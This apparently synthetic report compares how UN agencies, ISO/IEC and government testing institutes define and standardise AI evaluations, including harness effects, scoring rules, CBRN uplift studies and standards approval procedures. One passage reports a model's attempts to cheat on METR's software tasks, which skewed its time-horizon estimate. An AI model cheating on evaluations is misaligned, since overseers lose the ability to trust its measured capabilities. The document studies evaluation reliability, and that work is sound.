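# Coordinating AI Testing Methods Across UN Bodies, Standards Organisations and Weapons-Control Agencies

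## What an AI evaluation consists of and which bodies are involved

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, using stated tasks, conditions and scoring. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes, universities and private testing firms also evaluate them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Much of the concern is about whether frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability, could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Several international bodies now write rules for AI testing or have specialist knowledge it needs, but their methods and terms only partly match.

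Two organisations can test the same model and report different results, and readers often cannot tell whether the model differed or only the testing method. A well-documented case from July 2026 involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness, the software that shows the model each game state and carries its moves back. It scored 38.3% on the same games in OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI attributes the difference to memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's software kept the reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but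 it described both set-ups, so readers can see what changed.

Most published results do not allow such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 96.5% of results, at least one detail needed for a rerun was missing, most often the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Where several parties had reported, scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 7.2% of model–benchmark pairs, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported on the same metric. The threshold ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of these differences.

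### The parts of an evaluation

The choice of tasks determines what a score can mean. OpenAI reports a benchmark score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.3% on the public games alone, both using ARC Prize's harness. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from an international network of government testing bodies, asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose tasks. It also warns about contamination, where a model was trained on the test questions and scores higher than it would on new ones, and saturation, where the leading models all score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

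A model's name does not fully identify what an institute tested. Companies that host the same model may run it with different memory limits or store its numbers at lower precision to save money, and NAAIMES notes that this can materially change its capabilities. Results also depend on whether safeguards are on, because they may make a model refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered. The test then measures the protected product and provides little evidence of the model's underlying knowledge.

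Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. In a second harness, which used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. An institute that reported the effort setting but not the harness would omit the larger influence on the score.

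Small choices in the wording and scoring of a test can matter as much. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper on running and testing such models, compared combinations of prompt template (the fixed text around each question) and scoring method. It reports a spread of 56 points for one model, caused by a template and a scoring position that did not fit together. Even the three compatible combinations differed by two points. Scoring the answer a model writes, rather than comparing the probabilities it assigns to each option, changed results by 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points on Mistral-7B. Because the effect varies by model, no fixed correction can remove it afterwards.

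The choice of scaffold or harness, the tools and software around a model, depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize treats its standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the provider's harness as a measure of what the model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Both aims are reasonable, but mixing them leads to misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% from one harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the other.

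Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far scaffolds disturb comparisons across 22 benchmarks. They used generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores by its source. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and s scaffolds, their formula amounts to:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

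V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models. V(model × task) and V(model × scaffold) are the variance from how well particular models suit particular tasks or scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by t but does not change the scaffold term. In the data, the ranking of complete systems (model plus scaffold) was consistent, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Reliabilities for the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised them by at most about 0.10. Each benchmark in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds, so any single estimate is rough. Even so, institutes that agreed on a set of tasks but kept their own scaffolds could disagree about which model is more capable.

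The number of attempts affects both the noise in a result and its meaning. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 on 15 customer-service tasks and 0.867 in a rerun with identical settings, a difference of two tasks. Changing the scaffold shifted the result by at most four tasks. Evaluators can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would then pass about 83% of the time with five tries. Whether that is the right figure for a misuse test depends on whether a real attacker could recognise a failure and try again.

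Two institutes with identical test logs could publish results more than twenty times apart if they used different scoring rules. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement.

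A baseline is what people achieve without the AI system, and evaluators compare the system's score with it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the benchmark's efficiency measure. A model that scores 50% therefore looks slightly better than the average tester by OpenAI's estimate, but far short of what people can do by ARC Prize's description.

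The last part is the threshold, a result that the evaluator or developer decides in advance will trigger stronger safeguards or a decision about release. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, obtain the same score and reach opposite decisions.

### Benchmarks, methods, standards and conformity assessment

People use several of these terms interchangeably, which causes problems when institutions try to reach agreements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. An evaluation method is everything needed to repeat an evaluation: the tasks, the model settings and tools, the scoring rules, the comparison group and the threshold. Institutions that share a benchmark therefore share only part of a method. Even the testing institutes have not agreed on the terms. According to a footnote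 in the NAAIMES guidance, the document uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests, while others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance for repeated use and that a recognised standards organisation has adopted through an agreed procedure. It may specify a full test method or only require testers to report certain details. The network's guidance is not a standard, and neither is the draft it builds on, NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as preliminary practice for voluntary adoption.

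Conformity assessment is a formal check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product or process meets a standard. The organisation that writes a standard does not have to do the checking. ISO, for example, publishes standards but does not certify anyone. An assessment checks only what its standard covers, so a laboratory could pass an assessment of its record-keeping and still run a test that measures the wrong thing.

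### CBRN risk, threat models and uplift

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons harm through toxic substances, and biological weapons through disease-causing organisms or the toxins that living things produce. Nuclear weapons produce a nuclear explosion, while radiological weapons spread radioactive material without one. The materials, skills and obstacles differ so much that evaluators could learn little about any of the four from one general "CBRN score".

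Evaluators therefore start from a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and which steps are hardest. One threat model might describe a single person with no laboratory training, and another a well-funded group with professional chemists. An AI system that explains textbook material clearly could help the untrained person but not the group. If the hardest step is obtaining a controlled material, an AI system's ability to answer exam questions may not change the danger much.

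Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system, compared with a baseline such as internet search. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task with internet search alone, and 25 of another 100 complete it with search and the AI system, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group also had a good textbook and 20 of its members succeeded, the uplift would be only five percentage points, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

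Uplift studies need human participants, so they are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (GPAI is general-purpose AI) offers separate suggestions for uplift studies and benchmark evaluations. The NAAIMES guidance covers only automated evaluations, which score answers without direct human judgement of each item, and refers readers to RAND for uplift. It also excludes safeguard testing and any assessment that depends on specialist expertise. The common guidance so far therefore omits several of the methods that matter most for CBRN risk.

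ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its summary of the Canadian post, adds that evaluators should withhold sensitive details such as CBRN datasets, to prevent misuse and keep the questions out of training data. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls this "selective disclosure". It makes CBRN tests harder for other institutes to rerun, because the details they would need are often unpublished.

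### The bodies and their legal status

Writers often apply the term "UN agency" loosely to organisations that are not UN agencies. The table covers the bodies that feature most in proposals for shared testing. "The Network" refers to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued the NAAIMES guidance.

| Body | Legal status | Members | Present role in AI testing |
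|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN specialised agency | Over 190 states; companies and universities also take part | AI standards, a shared standards database, testing workshops |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Non-governmental association, outside the UN | About 170 national standards bodies | AI standards, jointly with IEC |
| International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Non-governmental association, outside the UN | About 90 national committees | AI standards, jointly with ISO |
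| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) | Office of the UN Secretariat | None of its own | Outside the Network; disarmament and biorisk coordination |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Independent treaty organisation within the UN system; not a specialised agency | About 180 states | Outside the Network; nuclear expertise |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Independent treaty organisation, outside the UN | 193 states | Outside the Network; chemical weapons expertise |
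| World Health Organization (WHO) | UN specialised agency | Over 190 states | Outside the Network; health expertise, including AI in health |
| The Network | Cooperation among government bodies, without a founding treaty | Nine countries and the EU | Testing guidance and joint testing exercises |

A specialised agency such as ITU or WHO has its own constitution, member states and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement. UNODA has none of these. Its staff work for the Secretary-General, and it would normally need a mandate from member states before taking on a large new task. The IAEA has its own statute and reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, created the OPCW, which cooperates with the UN under an agreement but is not part of it. ISO and IEC are private associations under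 Swiss law. Their members are national standards organisations, some governmental and some private, and their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Some of these bodies already work together. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes a database of AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and two engineering organisations. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, lead the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group has more than 40 member entities, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). UNODA and WHO have led a joint working group on biological risk since 2020. UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)* lists the group's current work as information-sharing, crisis management and outreach, and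 does not mention testing AI models.

The Network has the testers but a much narrower membership. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) dates its founding to November 2024 and lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Russia belong to ITU, the IAEA, the OPCW and WHO, but not to the Network. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) offers guidance to outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, so its intended users extend well beyond the ten members.

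Views differ on who should lead. Some want the standards bodies ITU, ISO and IEC to write common test methods, because these bodies have wide membership and established procedures for reaching agreement. Others want the government institutes in the Network to lead, because they run tests themselves and can revise a method as models change. Supporters of a more specialised proposal would bring the IAEA, the OPCW, WHO and UNODA into CBRN testing, because they think AI testers cannot judge weapons risks alone. Opponents would keep CBRN tests within national governments, where officials can better protect classified knowledge and dangerous results.

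## The case for common test methods through ITU, ISO and IEC

Governments are more likely to trust a foreign test result if their own experts helped write the method. This is the main argument for working through ITU, ISO and IEC, which have far more members than the Network. China and Russia, for example, had no part in writing the Network's guidance. SC 42, the subcommittee in which ISO and IEC write their AI standards, held a plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026. The hosts expected more than 35 national bodies, with experts from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Russian experts take part in ITU's work. At ITU's July 2026 summit, researchers from two Russian universities presented a Central Asian "sandbox" for benchmarking AI, according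 to RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), a news item from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states.

Wider membership can also expose problems that a small group would miss. *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the AI testing organisation Future Ethics, reports an example from the UN's scientific panel on AI. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, AI translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and mixed up "antibiotics" with "insecticide". Testers who cannot read Tigrinya would not notice such errors and could also miss a dangerous answer in that language.

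Common test methods are meant to let a test run in Nairobi carry the same weight in New York, a comparison that ITU's report on its 2025 summit makes when discussing the Open Alignment Assurance Initiative. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI leads this initiative, which would link academic, corporate and national laboratories under a common protocol. For the Nairobi result to count in New York, both laboratories must follow the same written method, an outside body must confirm that each is competent, the two countries must recognise each other's checks, and an authority in New York must agree to rely on the result. IEC already runs a similar arrangement for electrical equipment, the CB Scheme, in which certification bodies in participating countries accept one another's test reports. Supporters can cite this as a working precedent, although the electrical properties of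 an appliance are much easier to define than the dangerous capabilities of an AI model.

### What ITU's 2025 workshops found

ITU held two workshops on AI testing at its AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in July 2025. Speakers at the first described gaps in current methods. At the second, on 9 July, participants split into groups on capacity building, standards and institutions, and each group proposed next steps. ITU's member states did not vote on these proposals.

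Vocabulary was a problem in both workshops. ISO, NIST, ITU, the OECD and the engineering association IEEE all have detailed terms for risk, control and evidence, but ITU reports that these vocabularies overlap only partly and that translating between them is slow and error-prone. The proposed remedy was a single open glossary that maps terms from existing standards onto one another, which the standards bodies would be invited to check and refine. A mapping is easier to negotiate than a new vocabulary because each organisation can keep its own terms. SC 42 has a partial model in ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI concepts. SC 42's testing documents use this standard for the stages of an AI system's life.

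Differences in protocol are harder to fix. Several laboratories now run detailed safety evaluations, but one laboratory can rarely run another's protocol or combine the results. The benchmarks that many laboratories share mostly measure accuracy or speed, and few cover unusual safety failures, long-term planning or social influence. A standards body that adopted the most widely used tests would therefore do little to address misuse risks. The Dutch research organisation TNO also reported finding few openly available tools for assessing the security of AI systems, which leaves poorer institutions with fewer tools to build on.

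ITU's report also compares buying an AI system to buying a car from a dealer who answers questions about speed, safety and running costs with praise and certificates instead of figures. Companies that buy a customer-service chatbot are in a similar position, the report argues, because the available measurements usually describe the underlying model and reveal little about the complete product. It proposes a "quality index" for each type of use, made up of several indicators that an independent tester could measure. This is a more demanding goal than certification, since two products can meet the same standard and still differ greatly in quality.

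The group on capacity building noted that access to AI models is limited and unequal, and that the ability to test them varies widely between regions. ITU membership cannot solve this problem because it does not entitle a country's laboratory to an unreleased model. Companies decide who gets early access unless bound by a law or contract, and ITU standards are voluntary. If a British institute tests a model before release with its safeguards off, and a Kenyan laboratory can only use the public version, their results will not be comparable, even if both follow the same document carefully.

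The standards group proposed technical reports that map existing standards on AI testing, followed by pre-standardisation work, in which experts settle terms and identify research gaps before anyone drafts a standard. ITU usually does this work in focus groups, which are temporary and open to non-members. The participants listed misuse, cyber risks and biological risks among the subjects for collaboration, and asked for continuing dialogue on security testing of frontier models. The group on institutions wanted organisations to take complementary roles and avoid duplicating work.

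### What followed in 2026

ITU returned to the subject of testing at its July 2026 summit, which was separate from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A workshop on 8 July covered the evaluation of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The agenda that Future Ethics published beforehand included evaluation methods, global benchmarking and routes to standardisation, and described the session as exploratory.

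A second workshop, on 10 July, covered benchmarking and "AI-powered testing". RCC reports that speakers discussed how to monitor systems for declining performance, and how to use AI to design tests, run them and write test scripts. Such tools could make testing cheaper, but using AI to test a telephone network is a different task from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Supporters of the process emphasise openness, but only people with an ITU member account can read the outcomes document written by the chair of the responsible study group (ITU, 2026).

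The most concrete follow-up is a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which ITU announced on 9 July 2026. Its planned outputs include common terminology, a standardisation roadmap, and security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. It will first meet in Paris in November 2026 and again in Geneva in January 2027. The group takes up the 2025 ideas of shared terms and pre-standardisation but applies them mainly to questions such as how one agent can verify another's identity, and its listed tasks do not include CBRN misuse.

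The work is also spread across three of ITU's study groups, which are its permanent expert committees. ITU (2025) assigns testing to Study Group 11, which received the outcomes of the July benchmarking workshop. It assigns security to Study Group 17, which the new focus group reports to, and multimedia to Study Group 21, which produces the standards on evaluating foundation models. A small country that wanted to influence AI testing would need experts in all three groups, as well as in SC 42.

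ITU, ISO and IEC have tried to reduce this fragmentation with their AI Standards Exchange Database, launched at the 2025 summit. It now also includes standards from ETSI and TTA, a European and a South Korean standards body, according to *AI for Good 2026*, an article by the director of ITU's standardisation bureau (Onoe, 2026). Experts have many standards to search, since ITU alone has published or is developing more than 470 on AI by its own count (ITU, 2025). They can use the database to find two standards that define "robustness" differently, but they still have to reconcile the definitions themselves.

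In the same document, ITU announced the second International AI Standards Summit, which the three organisations scheduled for 2 and 3 December 2025 in Seoul. The first took place in New Delhi in 2024, alongside the conference at which ITU's members set its standards programme. The summits bring together people who write standards and people who use them. ITU's study groups and SC 42 still draft and approve the standards, so a summit can help them avoid duplicating work but cannot adopt a test method.

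### How a test method becomes a standard

At ITU, a study group registers a proposed standard as a work item, and experts from member states and companies draft it. When the group considers the text mature, it gives its "consent", and the secretariat publishes the draft for a four-week "last call". If members send only editorial corrections, ITU approves the text. If they raise other issues, the experts revise it and ITU opens a further three-week review. If members still have comments, the text goes back to the next study group meeting.

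ITU's *Standards approval* reports that this approval process takes two months on average and at least five weeks. Until the mid-1990s, approval and publication took about four years. Standards with regulatory implications still follow an older, slower procedure, which could delay a safety test that governments want to write into law.

The two months do not include drafting, which took almost 26 months for ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), also known as F.748.77. ITU registered the work item on 22 August 2023, and the study group gave its consent on 17 October 2025. Approval followed 58 days later, on 14 December 2025. Further changes to the approval procedure could therefore save only a few weeks. ITU recorded the standard as approved in the form that members saw during the last call, which suggests either broad agreement or limited scrutiny.

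ISO and IEC have more stages and more votes. The table follows the procedure that ISO sets out for a full international standard.

| Stage | What happens | Time and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members of the committee decide whether to start | Three-month vote; a simple majority, with at least five members nominating experts |
| Preparation | A working group drafts the text | No fixed period; experts act independently of their governments |
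| Committee | Committee members comment and vote on drafts | Repeated until they reach consensus |
| Enquiry | All ISO members can comment and vote | Three months; two-thirds of participating committee members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members vote yes or no on the final text | Two months; same majorities |
| Publication | ISO's secretariat publishes the standard | No vote |

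A standards project on the default path has 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 months to reach publication, according to Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for people who write standards. The course also says that committees can shorten the process by skipping the committee vote, and that they normally skip the final vote.

The rule on negative votes gives an approved standard much of its value, because a small group of enthusiastic countries cannot push one through if more than a quarter of voting members object. But the rule also lets a large minority delay a test it finds inconvenient, and it encourages drafters to choose wording that nobody will oppose.

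SC 42 has so far used technical specifications for AI testing. These need approval from the committee but not from the whole ISO membership, and they suit subjects where methods are still developing. Germany's standards body lists the ISO/IEC (2025) overview of AI testing as a "pre-standard". ISO reviews technical specifications within three years, compared with five for a full standard. This route is quicker, but it gives up some of the wide agreement that supporters give as the reason for using ISO.

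### What the existing testing standards contain

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Its parts are at very different stages.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Draft issued in 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm | Drafting stage since April 2025 |
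| 8 | Quality assessment of systems that answer written prompts | Approved project, under development |

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies an existing series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose suitable practices and techniques. The standard gives laboratories a common way to organise their work, but two laboratories could follow it and still ask a frontier model entirely different questions.

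Parts 7 and 8 are closer to what frontier testing requires. ISO/IEC's scope for Part 7 includes terms for red teaming, the choice of objectives and routes of attack, and methods for planning and running an exercise. Part 8 will combine quality and safety assessment with methods such as red teaming and offer guidance on analysing and documenting results, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an overview by the certification company SGS. If Part 7 took the full 36 months that Standards Norway gives for an international standard, it would appear in April 2028, but it could be ready sooner as a technical specification.

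Singapore is the main sponsor of Part 8, which builds on the country's own testing toolkit and its guide to testing applications based on language models. IMDA and EnterpriseSG call it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. That claim is premature. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists Part 8 as an approved work item, which means the committee has accepted the project but not yet agreed the text. The claim also holds only if "of its kind" is read narrowly, since ITU approved a benchmark standard for foundation models, F.748.44, in March 2025.

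F.748.44 sets requirements for test datasets, methods and tools, and covers both automated and human scoring. Its chapters on model capabilities cover understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. ITU's table of contents for the standard has no heading for misuse or dangerous capabilities. Study Group 21 has also produced standards for particular kinds of model. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* lists one for models that combine text with images or sound, and another for measuring how quickly a language model service responds. These standards help buyers choose a product, which is a reasonable purpose for an industrial standard, but they do not show a government whether the product is safe to release.

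The more recent F.748.77 is broader. Its workflow starts with analysing the assessment's purpose, continues with preparing datasets and running the tests, and ends with analysis and possible publication. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) lists accuracy, reliability and security among its criteria, and says assessment tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models. Reuel and colleagues found that most published results leave out settings, which a disclosure rule would address, but such a rule would not settle which harness or safeguards to use in a CBRN test.

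ITU and SC 42 have also not produced a joint method. The ITU entry for F.748.77 lists SC 42 as a group to consult, but lists no equivalent ISO/IEC document. ITU therefore has a framework for assessing foundation models, and ISO and IEC have a separate series on testing AI systems. Supporters of a common method would have to persuade these bodies to agree on one before others could adopt it.

### What a common definition can repair

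A shared vocabulary could prevent two bodies from reporting different results for the same test. In an invented example, two bodies send the same 1,000 harmful requests to Model A and look at the same answers. The model complies fully in 50 answers, complies partly in 70 and refuses in 880. The first body counts only full compliance as unsafe and correctly reports 5%, while the second also counts partial compliance and correctly reports 12%.

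A reader who saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that something real had changed. Chance would not explain the gap, because with 1,000 independent answers the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points around the first figure and 2 points around the second. Changing the definition can even reverse a comparison between models, as a second set of invented results shows.

| | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal | Unsafe by the first definition | Unsafe by the second definition |
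|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 880 | 5% | 12% |
| Model B | 30 | 110 | 860 | 3% | 14% |

Model B looks safer by the first definition but more dangerous by the second, so a government trying to buy the safer model would choose differently depending on which laboratory it consulted.

The glossary proposed in 2025 would help here if it recorded how the terms relate. Every answer that the first body calls unsafe is also unsafe for the second, but the reverse is not true. An entry that treated the two uses of "unsafe" as equivalent would add to the confusion. Even a correct entry would not let anyone convert 5% into 12%, because the conversion requires the number of partial answers, so the bodies would also need a reporting rule. If both published their counts of full compliance, partial compliance and refusal, any reader could calculate either percentage, and neither body would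 have to change its headline figure.

Even if the two bodies agreed on the categories, their graders could apply them differently. If graders at the second body decided that 20 of the 70 partial answers were refusals with some harmless background, its figure would fall from 12% to 10%, although its definition had not changed. Shared examples of borderline answers would reduce this problem, and the two bodies could check whether their graders agree by having both groups score the same sample.

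Even under the same definition, if one body used more persuasive prompts or tested in another language, the bodies' percentages would come from different tests. Counting answers also does not measure the harm they could do. Most of the 50 full answers might repeat what is in any textbook, while a single partial answer might solve the hardest step in making a weapon. Only someone who knows that process could recognise the difference, and people with that knowledge rarely work on AI terminology.

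Common test methods would still leave countries with different risk thresholds. ITU's report says these differences affected joint testing, citing work by Japan and the United Kingdom on whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Standards bodies can require each government to state its threshold in advance, but a technical committee has little authority to choose that threshold.

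### Whether standards can keep up with models

The most common objection to this approach, which also appears in ITU's report, is that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate is soon out of date. The objection would hold even if updates were much rarer. A developer that changed its model every three months would release three new versions before an annual certificate expired. Standards also age while they are being developed, and F.748.77 took 28 months from registration to approval.

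Supporters reply that the parts that change fastest can be kept outside the standard. A committee could set the terms, the reporting rules and the requirements for laboratory competence, while a smaller group updated the test questions. ISO already does this with country codes. Its standard, ISO 3166, sets out how the codes work, and a maintenance agency changes individual entries without waiting for a new edition. Similarly, the OPCW's proficiency tests for chemical laboratories use new samples in each round.

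This reply applies best to laboratory competence. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, dates from 2017 and covers areas such as training staff, keeping records and validating methods. An AI laboratory that kept proper records of its model versions and software settings would prevent many disputes over results, whatever model it was testing.

Detailed reporting rules can go out of date within a few years. A list of required details from August 2023, when ITU began work on F.748.77, would probably have included temperature and the limit on output length, but might well have omitted reasoning effort and whether the software kept the model's private reasoning between moves. OpenAI and ARC Prize found in 2026 that these last two settings could change a score severalfold. A durable standard would require testers to report everything another laboratory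 needs to rerun the test, and leave the detailed list to an annex that experts can revise quickly.

Terms also change. ITU noted in 2025 that there was no clear international consensus on how AI agents, agentic AI, physical AI and embodied AI differ. Words for the basic parts of a test, such as "baseline" or "threshold", should last longer than names for the latest type of product. A glossary that began with these testing terms would be useful sooner and need fewer revisions.

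How quickly a certificate goes out of date depends on what it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and SGS describes the 42119 series as a companion to it. A certificate for a company's management system does not lapse whenever the company updates a model, but it gives a buyer little information about that model. For the model itself, a dated test result for a named version would be more accurate than an annual certificate, especially if the standard specified which changes required a new test, such as additional training, new tools or weaker safeguards.

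Some organisations already use rolling audits and continuous red teaming, in which they test a system repeatedly as it changes. ITU reports that the data from these tests seldom leave the organisation that produced them. A common reporting format would make the results easier to share, but companies would still need a reason to share them.

CBRN tests need the same separation between stable rules and changing tasks, because their questions must be kept secret. Anyone can buy an ISO standard, so it could not contain the questions that UK AISI advises evaluators to withhold. The public standard could specify how to build a baseline, record the settings and grade the answers, while the questions were stored securely.

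Somebody must then write those questions and replace them as models improve. This requires early access to frontier models and staff who test them year-round. SC 42 holds plenary meetings twice a year, and ITU's new focus group on AI agents has yet to meet. The standards bodies could approve the rules for such a collection of tests, but they would need other institutions to keep it current.

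## The case for letting government testing institutes lead

Supporters of the government institutes argue that testers should try a method on real models before anyone turns it into a standard. Faults often appear only when several teams run the method and compare results, which takes engineers, computing power and access to the models. The institutes in the Network have these to varying degrees, and some test frontier models before release. The Network has also worked quickly, publishing three joint exercises in the eight months from November 2024 to July 2025, in which several institutes tested the same models under a common plan. ITU took 28 months for F.748.77 alone, but it had to satisfy a far larger membership, and none of the Network's exercises produced a method that anyone was obliged to use.

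### What the Network's members have agreed

The Network took its present name in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members also renewed their focus on the science of measurement, and the UK became Network Coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change in focus as a move away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. Earlier that year, the British and American members had removed "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All the members belong to governments with their own aims, and CAISI (2026), which hosted the San Diego meeting, has said it will continue to advocate for US interests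 in the Network.

In February 2026 the members published eight practices they agreed on and five questions they had not settled. The table lists the practices in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

| Agreed practice | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the evaluation is for before designing it, and state this in the report |
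| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods, choices and reasons so that others can repeat the work |
| Settings that fit the purpose | Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its expected performance in real use, and adjust prompts and settings to match |
| Quality assurance | Check both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited |
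| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation individually, including any effort to draw out the model's abilities |
| Understandable findings | Write the main conclusions so that non-specialists can follow them |
| Validity | Give uncertainty estimates and design tests that resemble real conditions |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether performance and safeguards change with language and place |

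The open questions were:

- Should evaluations use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators prioritise when they have limited money, staff and time?
- What information should they share, and what should they withhold?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should they test complete AI systems, as opposed to models alone?

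Members could agree on the eight practices fairly easily because they leave the difficult choices to each evaluator. Two institutes could follow all of them and still use different tasks, prompts and thresholds. The question about risk models is the most important one for CBRN testing, because a risk model is much the same as a threat model. Some participants pointed out that evaluators do not always aim to measure risk, for instance when they run a public benchmark, but this does not help anyone design a CBRN test.

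By July 2026 members had published posts on three of the questions. Canada's post covered what to share. France's institute, INESIA, advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform, then run light tests to see whether more resource-intensive ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute recommended testing complete systems in realistic environments and scoring the results with a combination of fixed rules, language models and people. UK AISI reports that members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

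### The first exercise, November 2024

The three exercises grew in size and difficulty.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |
| Also took part | Other members gave advice | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea; US helped analyse cybersecurity results | Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
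| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each half of the exercise |
| Subjects | Mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, outside cybersecurity |

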